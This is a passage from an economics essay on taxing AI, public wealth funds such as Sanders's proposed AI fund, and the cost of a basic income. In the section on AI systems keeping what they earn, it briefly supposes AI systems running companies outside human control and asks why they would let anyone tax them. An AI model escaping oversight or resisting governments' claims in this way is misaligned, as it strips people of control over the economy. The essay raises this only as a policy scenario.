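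Some economists see a stronger case for taxing automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argued that American companies automate too much because labour is taxed more heavily than capital. A firm may replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive because the machine is taxed less. But this argument supports lower taxes on wages as much as higher taxes on robots. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that governments should start taxing AI when people in office jobs begin to consider switching to manual work. Policymakers could watch for this in surveys and job applications.

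### Compute and tokens

AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text or image that a model processes or produces. A token tax adds a charge to each sale. A compute tax applies earlier, to the chips, the data centre or the number of calculations.

Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes on consumers but would exempt businesses. Suppose a company can do a task with AI for $100 or with the next best method for $105. A 10 per cent token tax raises the cost of AI to $110, so the company uses the other method. The government collects nothing, and the task uses $5 more of society's resources. When businesses do pay the tax, it can also build up as each company passes the cost on to the next. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

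If the other method is a person, however, the tax saves a job. Earlier work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz found that taxes on labour-replacing technology can push companies to develop tools that help workers instead. This benefit may justify some waste from the tax while workers still have skills to build on, but it disappears once AI outperforms them at nearly everything.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for token taxes. Governments could charge the tax where people use a model, even if the data centre is abroad, so countries without AI companies could collect some revenue. To catch cheating, inspectors would first check token counts from outside the system. They could then apply standard rates based on typical use, and finally examine the company's systems directly. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the technical methods for these checks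 still need work, and that countries with powerful AI industries might try to block the tax.

A fixed tax per token would be a poor design because it would take a larger share of the price of cheap models than of expensive ones, and a company could reduce its bill by packing more text into each token. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Neither tax would apply to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because there is no sale to tax. A tax on computation could cover such companies, but only if inspectors could measure how much computation private data centres perform.

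Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model could go to the government. At Anthropic's latest revenue rate of $68 billion a year, that would raise $2 billion a year, or about $6 per American. In the third quarter it would have cost the company $510 million, almost doubling its operating loss unless customers paid more. A revenue tax is harder to dodge than a profit tax, but companies owe it even if they earn no economic rent.

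### What companies and governments have proposed

In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy options that matched taxes to the severity of the disruption. The options for moderate disruption included taxes on compute or tokens. Those for faster change also included public funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes and low-rate taxes on business wealth. In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supported progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and warned the rich that if they blocked a sensible version, they would get a badly designed one.

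OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests relying more on taxes on corporate income and capital gains, and exploring taxes on automated labour. It describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", so they commit the company to very little.

AI companies have an interest in which taxes governments choose. Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting business customers, which would spare the companies a tax on much of what they sell. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis. The exemption follows from a standard result in tax theory that predates Anthropic by decades.

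Governments have moved slowly. Dizikes reported that South Korea reduced its incentives for companies to install robots, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one. In June, the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) listed several calls for new taxes in the United States. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wanted to tax computing power, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson thought such a tax was worth considering as a way to slow automation. President Trump wanted AI companies to "give something back to the public".

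How a government spends the revenue can matter more than which of these taxes it picks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a higher capital tax reduces inequality in the short run if the revenue goes to everyone as equal payments. The reduction is smaller if the revenue subsidises wages, and inequality rises if it subsidises AI. Governments could also collect the tax in shares instead of cash, a proposal that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces to the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz.

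### If AI systems keep what they earn

A consumption tax raises money only when people consume, so it would raise little relative to output in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. In that stage, AI systems produce most of the world's output and use most of it to build more data centres and power plants. This could happen because the systems run companies on their own, or because a few human owners already have everything they want to buy. A cash-flow tax fails here too, because a company that reinvests all its income can deduct all of it and owes no tax.

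At this point Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself. They compare the problem to harvesting a tree that is still growing. Suppose AI capital grows by 20 per cent a year, so that $1,000 becomes $1,200 after the first year. A 4 per cent tax then gives people $48 and leaves $1,152 to grow, while a 10 per cent tax gives them $120 and leaves $1,080. The higher tax raises more at first, but after about 14 years the lower one raises more every year.

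In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent a year. But this result depends on how people weigh present consumption against a richer future. Under another standard assumption, and with capital growing by 20 per cent a year, the best rate is about 11 per cent, because people will be so much better off later that it makes sense to take more now.

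Weinzierl finds this stage less alarming if people remain in charge of AI, because governments already know how to tax capital. If people are no longer in charge, Weinzierl asks why AI systems would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's formula doesn't address that problem, because they assume the government can always collect taxes.

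## Setting up a public fund that owns part of the AI companies

A government can own part of the AI companies as well as tax them. It would normally keep its shares in a public wealth fund, a pool of assets whose returns the government spends or pays out to citizens. The fund's designers have to decide how it gets shares, who votes them, whether it owns anything besides AI companies, and how much it pays out each year.

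### The American proposals

The most ambitious plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would give a new federal fund half of every large AI company. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000 annually.

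OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in its April policy paper. According to an online summary, *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would supply some of the starting money, and the fund would invest in both AI firms and other businesses. OpenAI later offered some of its own shares, between 1 and 5 per cent according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, which also reported that talks with White House officials had gone on for more than a year. In July, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) described a version in which each leading American AI company would give a 5 per cent stake to a single government fund. OpenAI's stake would have been worth $42.6 billion.

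In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, counts more than 20 companies in which his administration has since taken or announced stakes. In June 2026, Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might own shares. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan.

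None of these proposals is law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The White House talks were still preliminary in July, and a deal of that size would probably need an act of Congress too. Since then, Anthropic has announced its own fund and SpaceX has promised shares to children, but neither gift would give the government a stake.

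Sanders cites Norway's fund as a model. The Norwegian state owned the oil under its part of the North Sea, so it kept most of the profit, and since 1996 it has put the surplus into a fund that invests only abroad. The fund held about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. Sanders's fund would hold about $21,000 for each American.

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's offer, as reported in July | Norway's fund |
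|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its assets | A tax paid in new shares | Gifts from AI companies | Oil and gas revenue |
| Stake in each company | 50% | Up to 5% | Usually 1 or 2%, and never more than 10% of the votes |
| Holdings | AI companies | AI companies at first | Thousands of foreign companies, plus bonds and property |
| Control | Full votes and board seats | Not announced | Votes like any other shareholder |
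| Yearly payout | 5% of market value | Dividends to citizens, at a rate not announced | About 3%, to the government's budget |
| Manager | A seven-member commission | Not announced | A unit of the central bank |

### Getting the shares

A gift costs the public nothing at first, but the company decides how much to give and may want something in return. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose work inspired Sanders's bill, call the voluntary approach a form of corruption. They expect it to produce non-voting shares or private contracts that a later administration could cancel. OpenAI had something to bargain for at the time of the July talks, because the White House had just asked it to limit the launch of a new model to government-approved partners. People outside the talks couldn't tell whether OpenAI was offering shares in return for better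 treatment.

Buying shares avoids that suspicion, but the market price already includes the profit investors expect, so the government gains only if the shares return more than it pays in interest on the money it borrows. If it borrowed $1 trillion at 4 per cent and the shares returned 7 per cent, it would gain $30 billion a year, or about $88 per American, and taxpayers would carry the risk. Countries usually create wealth funds to invest a surplus (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026), but the United States has a large debt. Seizing shares would cost about as much as buying them, because the US Constitution requires fair compensation.

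Sanders's bill tries to avoid both problems by taxing companies in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and hand them to the Treasury, which would then own half. Nobody would need to value the company to work out the tax, which is an advantage over a wealth tax.

The tax would not really be a one-off. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of which the fund already owns, raises $10 billion from new investors to build data centres:

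| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | none | $10 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion |

The fund has gained $5 billion at the earlier owners' expense without putting in any money. Those owners would break even only if the $10 billion of data centres were worth $20 billion. A company that borrows or reinvests its own profit avoids the problem, so the rule favours NVIDIA over a young developer that depends on investors' money. Exempting shares that a company sells for cash at a fair price would fix this without reducing the value of the fund's holding.

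The bill applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Axios concluded that this would include Amazon, NVIDIA, Microsoft and SpaceX. Covering chip makers makes sense, since NVIDIA earns most of the industry's profit. But the threshold is abrupt, since a start-up worth $4 billion would owe nothing on receipts of $199 million but would owe shares worth $2 billion on receipts of $201 million. A stake that grew with the company's size would work better.

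Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The resulting companies could not share directors or run joint ventures. Axios compares this to separating a company's online and offline business in 1998, just before the distinction stopped making sense. A company such as Alphabet, which uses the same models in its search engine and its cloud services, would struggle to make the split in that time.

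### Who votes the shares

Under the bill, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would choose its seven members from lists from the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members could not own AI shares while in office or work for an AI company for five years afterwards. The president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, although American courts have been reconsidering how far Congress may limit a president's power to fire officials.

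These rules are stricter than those for Anthropic's fund, but when one party controls the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders write every list and can fill a majority of the seats (four of seven).

The commission would vote the fund's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority. It would also win most shareholder votes, because many small shareholders never vote. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so at Anthropic it would presumably get a special voting share equivalent to the co-founders'.

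The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this hurt shareholders. The annual payments depend on a high return, which is not one of these goals. These duties also make the $7 trillion estimate optimistic, because it relies on market prices from June, when investors expected the companies to be run for profit.

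A government could instead hold non-voting shares, which would give citizens a claim on profit without giving officials control of the company. A "golden share" is for control rather than profit, and lets its owner veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The American government has one in US Steel. The tax scholar Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, favours a golden share in the leading AI companies because he thinks regulation is a better reason than revenue for the state to hold a stake.

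If the aim is to share income, the fund doesn't need to steer the companies. Safety laws can do that, and they also apply to companies the fund has no stake in. But a fund with no votes is easy to cheat, since the founders could issue themselves more shares or sell the best technology to a company they own. A reasonable compromise would let the fund vote only on matters that affect the value of its shares, such as new share issues, mergers and deals with insiders.

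### AI companies or the whole market

Norway's fund turns oil money into assets that have little to do with oil, so a fall in the oil price can cut the country's current income without ruining its savings. A fund that holds only AI shares puts all its money in one volatile industry. It would insure workers against lost wages only if the profits from AI stayed with the AI companies.

In the first section's toy economy, a fund that owned a fifth of the AI firms would receive $32 a year with one seller and $2 with many. A fund that owned a twentieth of all capital, including the AI firms, would receive $30 with one seller and $22.50 with many. The broader fund would give up very little of the windfall, and its managers would not have to guess which companies will keep the profits.

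The fund could start with AI shares received as gifts or tax, then diversify by selling perhaps a tenth of them each year to buy shares in companies around the world. That would suit OpenAI's April proposal better than Sanders's bill, because each sale would reduce the commission's votes in the AI companies.

DeHaven, who writes for the Cato Institute, makes a more basic objection to the comparison with Norway. Norway's government already owned the oil, whereas private investors paid to create the AI companies. The bill's answer is that AI is a "public resource" because companies trained it on the public's books, code, art and conversations. This is a fair argument for some public claim on model developers, but it doesn't justify setting the claim at 50 per cent. It is much weaker for chip makers, whose products don't depend on that material. It would also support a claim by people in every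 country, since they all contributed to the training material, but Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

### The $1,000 payment

Sanders's arithmetic is correct. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. But the fund would have difficulty finding that much cash. If it owned half the companies, it would receive $350 billion in dividends only if the companies paid out $700 billion a year in total, more than two and a half times NVIDIA's yearly profit. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to shareholders last quarter. Half of that amount every quarter would give each American about $165 a year.

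The fund would have to sell shares to raise the rest, as Avi-Yonah points out. Under the bill, no payout may "require" a sale, so the commission could apparently still choose to sell, although Axios read the bill as forbidding sales. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 per cent to 30 per cent in a decade. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that such a large fund could sell regularly without losing its influence, which is plausible for a few years but not indefinitely.

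The bill also doesn't guarantee the payment. It authorises Congress to withdraw up to 5 per cent a year, less running costs, but Congress would have to pass a law each time. Congress could spend the money on health care, schools or housing instead of sending cheques.

Five per cent is probably too much if the fund is meant to last. Norway spends about 3 per cent because that is what it expects to earn in the long run after inflation. At that rate, Sanders's fund would pay $618 a person. His rule would also make payments unstable, because it uses the fund's average value over a single year. If the fund lost a quarter of its value and stayed at that level for a year, the payment would drop from $1,029 to $772. With a five-year average, it would drop only to $978 in the first year, giving households and Congress time to adjust.

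Giving people shares directly would make a payout rule unnecessary, but the shares would reach only those who claim them. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) celebrated the growth of the children's investment accounts through which SpaceX plans to give away shares. Two days earlier, IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Michael Dell Urges US Parents to Claim $250 Trump Accounts* (2026) reported that more than 90 per cent of the 25 million accounts Michael Dell had funded were unclaimed.

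### Is a tax in shares a taking of property?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Shareholders would argue that a law transferring half of a company to the state is such a taking, even if Congress calls it something else.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the government may collect taxes in goods as well as cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland tax oyster packers in empty shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. The case supports a tax in kind, but the packers gave up only some shells and still owned their whole businesses, while Sanders's tax would take half the ownership and the votes that go with it. A court might find that difference decisive.

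A second legal risk is that courts could treat the bill's tax as a "direct" tax, like a tax on owning land. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states according to population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls its tax an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from that rule, but the amount a company owes depends on its ownership, not on how much AI it sells or runs. A lower rate and the option to pay in cash would make the tax look more like an ordinary one.

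The bill would also be unfair to investors, because it would take a half stake in each AI company that succeeded without refunding anything to people who backed the failures. A profit tax introduced after the winners are known has the same fault.

Axios also asks whether the tax would hurt the people it is meant to help, since pension funds and retirement accounts own many of these shares. Some savers would lose money, but most people probably would not. Each American's part of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600, while each shareholder would lose half of their holding. If the fund treated everyone equally and kept its value, Americans who own less than about $41,000 of the affected shares would come out ahead. Wealthy shareholders and foreign investors would bear most of the cost.

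### Regulating a company and owning it

DeHaven compares a government that owns AI shares to a referee with money on the game. The government already investigates AI companies, buys from them and decides when they may release some of their models. If it also owned half of them, a strict decision would cost it money.

If a safety rule delayed new models and cut the companies' value by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. At a 5 per cent payout, every American would receive about $103 less a year, and the companies' lobbyists could put that number in an advertisement. If the fund held a 5 per cent stake in the same companies, each person would lose about $10 a year, which is much less likely to change a vote.

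The government already has some financial interest in every company it regulates, because it taxes their profits. The economist Dean Baker has argued for replacing the corporate tax with an equivalent block of shares for this reason. But voters would notice a smaller cheque from the fund, while few connect their own income with corporate tax receipts.

Ownership could also make officials more careful. Avi-Yonah warns that if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to stop a company it partly owned. Fear of that blame could equally tempt officials to hide a problem. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that officials in the boardroom would slow innovation. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, so he would not see this as a drawback.

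A fund that owns part of every leading developer has another conflict of interest, because it earns more when they compete less. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would help customers but shrink the payout. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals and makes fair competition one of its goals, but the incentive would remain. The fund would also have a reason to favour the companies it partly owned over newcomers.

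Separating the owner from the regulator would help. Norway's finance ministry sets the general rules for its fund and the central bank chooses the investments, nearly all of them in companies that Norway doesn't regulate. An American fund that held American AI companies would own companies its own government regulates, so its managers would need to be independent of the agencies that approve models and award contracts. Paying out a fixed percentage of a diversified fund would help more, because no single decision about AI would noticeably change anyone's cheque.

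### Bailouts and buying at the top

Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make money. If lenders believed that the government would never let a company it partly owned collapse, they would charge that company less interest and let it take bigger risks.

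Sanders's bill bars the fund from spending its money to rescue a failing company. Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money or repeal the ban, and politicians who had promised every citizen $1,000 a year from AI shares would be under great pressure to do so. The reported 5 per cent gifts would create less pressure. Norway's fund creates almost none, because any one company it invests in could fail with little effect on the budget.

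AI and chip shares fell sharply in October and November 2026, which showed the danger of buying at a peak. The damage from such a fall depends on how the fund got its shares. The table shows what would happen to a $700 billion fund, a tenth the size of Sanders's, if its shares fell by 25 per cent.

| | Shares from gifts or a tax | Shares bought with borrowed money |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the fall | $700 billion | $700 billion |
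| Assets after the fall | $525 billion | $525 billion |
| Debt | none | $700 billion |
| Net result | Yearly payout falls from $103 to $77 a person | Taxpayers owe $175 billion more than the fund owns, or $515 a person |

The public would own a half stake in the AI companies, so if they lost value, it would bear half the loss through smaller payments, even though the Treasury would not have spent anything on the shares. Sanders's office claims instead that the companies would bear the losses and not the federal government.

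A government that collects a tax in shares doesn't risk buying at the top of the market, because it receives the same fraction of the company at any price. A government that buys shares should spread its purchases over several years instead of spending everything in one month. The autumn's fall in share prices would be a loss only for a fund that had bought at higher prices, so it is a reason to spread purchases out rather than stay out of the market. Waiting until everyone agrees that a fund should own the shares could also be expensive, because they will cost far more by then if AI companies come to earn much of what workers earn now.

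## Setting the size of a basic income and counting its cost

Sanders's fund would pay each American about $1,000 a year. A universal basic income (UBI) of $1,000 a month would pay each adult twelve times as much.

### What counts as a basic income

A basic income is usually defined as cash paid regularly to every individual, with no means test or work requirement. This definition comes from *About basic income*, published by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and campaigners. It excludes one-off grants, vouchers and payments to households.

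Torry (2024) points out in *Basic Income A Brief History of the Idea* that this definition leaves open how much people get, how often, and who counts as "all". A payment of $10 a year to every citizen and one of $3,000 a month to every resident could both qualify. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* uses the term "guaranteed income" for regular, unconditional cash payments that go only to a chosen group.

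Several other policies compete with UBI for the same money.

| Policy | What people get | Weakness if AI takes most jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | Cash that shrinks as their income rises | The government must know everyone's current income |
| One-off capital grant | A lump sum, for example at 18 | Someone who loses the money gets no more |
| Free public services | Childcare, health care, care in old age | Services don't pay for rent or food |
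| Wage insurance | Part of the difference when they move to a worse-paid job | People who find no job get nothing |
| Wage subsidy | A top-up to low pay | People who find no job get nothing |
| Universal basic compute | A free allowance of AI use | They must sell it to buy anything else |

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants governments to adopt wage insurance, among other measures, according to *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026). If a policy covered half the lost pay, someone who went from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 job would get $10,000 a year.

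Sam Altman of OpenAI once favoured UBI but said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman now prefers public wealth funds or universal basic compute, which is an allowance of AI use. Such an allowance would suit someone who runs a business, but its market value would drop whenever AI got cheaper, whereas cash would buy more.

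### Gross and net cost

The United States had 73.1 million people under 18 in 2024, or 21.5 per cent of its population, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). That leaves about 267 million adults. If that number grows to 270 million, paying each adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, about a tenth of US gross domestic product (GDP).

This is the gross cost, which overstates the burden because many people would pay for some or all of their own UBI through higher taxes. The net cost counts only the money that moves from one person to another. Suppose four adults each receive $12,000, funded by a new 30 per cent tax on their other income.

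| Other income | New tax | UBI | Final income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $26,000 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 | none |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $82,000 | −$18,000 |

The gross cost is $48,000, which is exactly what the tax raises. The net cost is $18,000, and the richest person pays all of it. Someone breaks even when their tax equals their UBI, so the break-even income is the UBI divided by the tax rate: $12,000 ÷ 0.3 = $40,000.

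A negative income tax can produce the same final incomes. The government pays $12,000 to someone with no income and reduces the payment by 30 cents for each dollar earned, so it reaches zero at $40,000. People who earn more than that pay 30 per cent of the excess. The person on $20,000 gets $6,000 and ends up with $26,000. The person on $100,000 pays $18,000 and ends up with $82,000. Yet the government's budget shows payments of $18,000 instead of $48,000.

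*The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (World Economic Forum, 2017) estimates that paying $12,000 per adult citizen and $4,000 per child in the United States would have a net cost of about $900 billion a year. This estimate assumes either a 40 per cent flat tax or a negative income tax that withdraws 40 cents per dollar. *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) estimates a net cost of £45 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP, for a scheme that pays £8,040 per adult and £4,020 per child and takes back half of each extra pound that net recipients earn.

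The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that every workable UBI amounts to a negative income tax, and prefers an explicit one. The arithmetic is the same, but the timing differs. If officials base a negative income tax on last year's income, someone who loses their job in March may wait a year for help. With a UBI, the payments continue and the tax office collects any tax owed later. But a UBI needs a much larger budget, which is harder to get through a legislature.

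Low estimates of net cost also need care. The new tax comes on top of existing ones, so someone who already loses 30 cents of each extra dollar would keep only 40 cents. Net cost depends on people's wages, too. Suppose AI takes the jobs of the two middle earners in the example, and their combined $60,000 goes to the richest person as profit. The gross cost is still $48,000, but the net cost doubles to $36,000, because three people now live entirely on the fourth person's taxes. An estimate from a year when most adults had jobs is therefore a poor guide to the cost after AGI.

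The two workers who lost their jobs would have $12,000 each, down from $26,000 and $40,000. A $12,000 payment is about $4,000 below the official poverty line for an American living alone, so it would help people who lose their jobs but not fully replace their wages.

### How much profit AI would have to make

If a tax on AI profits covered the whole gross cost, the annual profits needed would be the number of adults times the yearly payment, divided by the tax rate. A payment of $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, so a 50 per cent tax would require profits of about $6.5 trillion a year.

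American companies earned $4.7 trillion before tax, at an annual rate, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Corporate Profits* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that profits then rose by $206 billion, to about $4.9 trillion. AI profits would therefore have to be about a third larger than all American corporate profits today, and about 25 times NVIDIA's. A 50 per cent tax on NVIDIA's present profit would pay each adult about $40 a month.

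| Monthly payment per adult | Gross cost per year | AI profit needed at a 25% tax | AI profit needed at a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.32 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.65 trillion |
| $500 | $1.6 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| $1,000 | $3.2 trillion | $13 trillion | $6.5 trillion |
| $2,000 | $6.5 trillion | $26 trillion | $13 trillion |

These figures assume that all of the tax is new revenue. AI companies already owe the 21 per cent federal corporate tax, and the government already spends it. If the 50 per cent rate included that tax, only 29 points would be available for UBI, and the profit needed for $1,000 a month would rise to $11.2 trillion.

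Much less AI profit is needed if the government also taxes back the payment from people who don't need it, because AI profits then have to cover only the net cost. The World Economic Forum puts that cost at $900 billion. Raising this with a 50 per cent tax would take $1.8 trillion of profit, about seven times what NVIDIA earns. So anyone designing a basic income to start soon should combine a levy on AI with ordinary taxes on high incomes or spending.

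Paying from investments would take longer. A public fund that spent 4 per cent of its assets a year would need to hold $300,000 for each adult, or $81 trillion in total. That is more than eleven times the size of the fund that Sanders's office projected.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed a way to pay a similar amount. Each year, companies above a certain size would hand over new shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay, in dollars, 2.5 per cent of their land's value. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and the money to every citizen over 18.

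Altman started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of private land, assumed that both would double within a decade, and took off 15 per cent because the taxes would make these assets less attractive.

| | Value after ten years | After the 15% fall | Yearly tax at 2.5% | Per adult (250 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $100 trillion | $85 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $8,500, in shares |
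| Land | $60 trillion | $51 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $5,100, in dollars |
| Total | $160 trillion | $136 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $13,600 |

Altman put the total at about $13,500. Less than 40 per cent of that would be cash, so only the money from the land tax is a basic income by BIEN's definition. Recipients could sell their shares, and people without a wage would have to do so.

The 15 per cent fall looks too small. If buyers want a 5 per cent return, a plot of land that earns $100 a year sells for $2,000. With a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of its price, they would pay only $1,333, a third less, because $100 minus $33 in tax is 5 per cent of $1,333. If companies and land both fell in value by a third, the payment would be about $10,700.

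The timing is also optimistic. Altman wanted to phase the taxes in and reach the full 2.5 per cent only once GDP had grown by half, which took 13 years the last time. At that pace, the full payment would miss its ten-year target. It could arrive sooner in a boom. If GDP kept growing at 6.2 per cent a year including inflation, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would grow by half in under seven years.

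Altman foresaw several ways the plan could go wrong. Citizens might keep voting themselves bigger payments, so a constitutional amendment would limit the tax rates. People might sell their future payments for cash today, so the law would forbid such sales. Companies might move abroad to escape the tax, so it would apply to any company that earned enough of its revenue in America.

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the plan with Altman in *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), a seminar transcript from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but expected people to move their wealth into things the tax didn't cover, such as bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman told listeners to take the essay's predictions about technology seriously but called its economic and policy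 predictions "probably bad".

### How capable would AI have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, tried to calculate how productive AI must become before the income it generates can fund a UBI. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, models an economy in which machines do a fixed share of tasks and people do the rest. AI capability, written γ, measures how productive machines are at their tasks compared with automation before AI. The threshold is:

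γ\* = [*b* ÷ (Θ × (1 − *c*) × *R*)]^σ

*R* is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of the machines when γ is 1. It equals α^(1/σ) × (*A* × κ)^(1 − 1/σ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Cost of the UBI as a share of GDP | 11% |
| Θ | Share of AI income that the public captures | 14.5%, from actual corporate tax payments |
| *c* | Share of AI income lost to running and compliance costs | 60%, from estimates of OpenAI's costs |
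| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 42% |
| σ | How easily one task can substitute for another | 0.66 |
| *A* | General productivity | 1.07 |
| κ | Capital stock divided by yearly output | 3.3 |

The last figure comes from a saving rate of 22 per cent, growth of 1.1 per cent and depreciation of 5.6 per cent a year. These values give an *R* of 14 per cent. The public captures 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent of *R* left after costs, which comes to 0.8 per cent of GDP. The public needs 11 per cent, about 13.5 times as much. Since 13.5 to the power of 0.66 is 5.6, Nayebi concludes that AI would have to make machines about 5.6 times as productive at their tasks.

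In this formula, a higher public share or more automatable tasks lowers the threshold for γ, and higher costs raise it. Capturing a third of AI income instead of 14.5 per cent cuts the threshold to 3.2, and a smaller payment, worth 5 per cent of GDP, cuts it to 3.3. Varying the costs gives thresholds from 4.8 to 7.6. Monopoly also lowers the threshold because it creates more profit to tax, though Nayebi warns that it leaves customers and governments dependent on a few suppliers.

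But the central result can't be right. If the public captures 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent left after costs, it gets 5.8 per cent of AI income. Even if AI income were the whole of GDP, that would be 5.8 per cent of GDP, about half of what the UBI costs, so no level of AI capability could close the gap.

| Share the public captures | Nayebi's threshold | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
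| 14.5% (US corporate tax) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norway's rate) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan's rate) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 100% | 1.6 | 28% |

The equation for output has a related fault. Nayebi puts γ in the same place as the share of tasks that machines do. Because tasks are hard to substitute for one another, raising γ works like giving the same machines more tasks, so output falls unless there is more capital. AI that makes machines better should raise output.

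The thresholds are therefore unreliable, but Nayebi's numbers understate the case for capturing more of the income. At a cost share of 60 per cent, the public must capture at least 27.5 per cent of AI income for an 11 per cent payment to be possible. That cost share is probably too high for a whole economy, since much of what OpenAI spends is income for NVIDIA and other suppliers, which governments can also tax. Even with no costs, though, funding the payment at a 14.5 per cent capture rate would require AI income equal to 76 per cent of GDP.

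### Should it replace existing benefits?

Replacing other benefits would pay for part of a UBI and spare people a lot of paperwork. It would also hurt those who get the most help now. A disabled person who receives $15,000 a year in benefits would lose $3,000 if a $12,000 UBI replaced them.

Governments could let people keep either their existing benefits or the basic income, whichever is larger. Nobody would then lose benefits, but with a basic income of $12,000, someone with $8,000 in benefits would gain only $4,000, while someone with no benefits and a good salary would gain $12,000 before tax. Gale supports UBI as a supplement to existing programmes, partly because the American system does more for the working poor than for poor people without jobs.

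A UBI meant to supplement existing benefits can replace some of them by accident. Many benefits go only to people below an income limit, and the UBI could push recipients over it. The law has to specify which programmes will not count the payment as income.

### Rents and other prices

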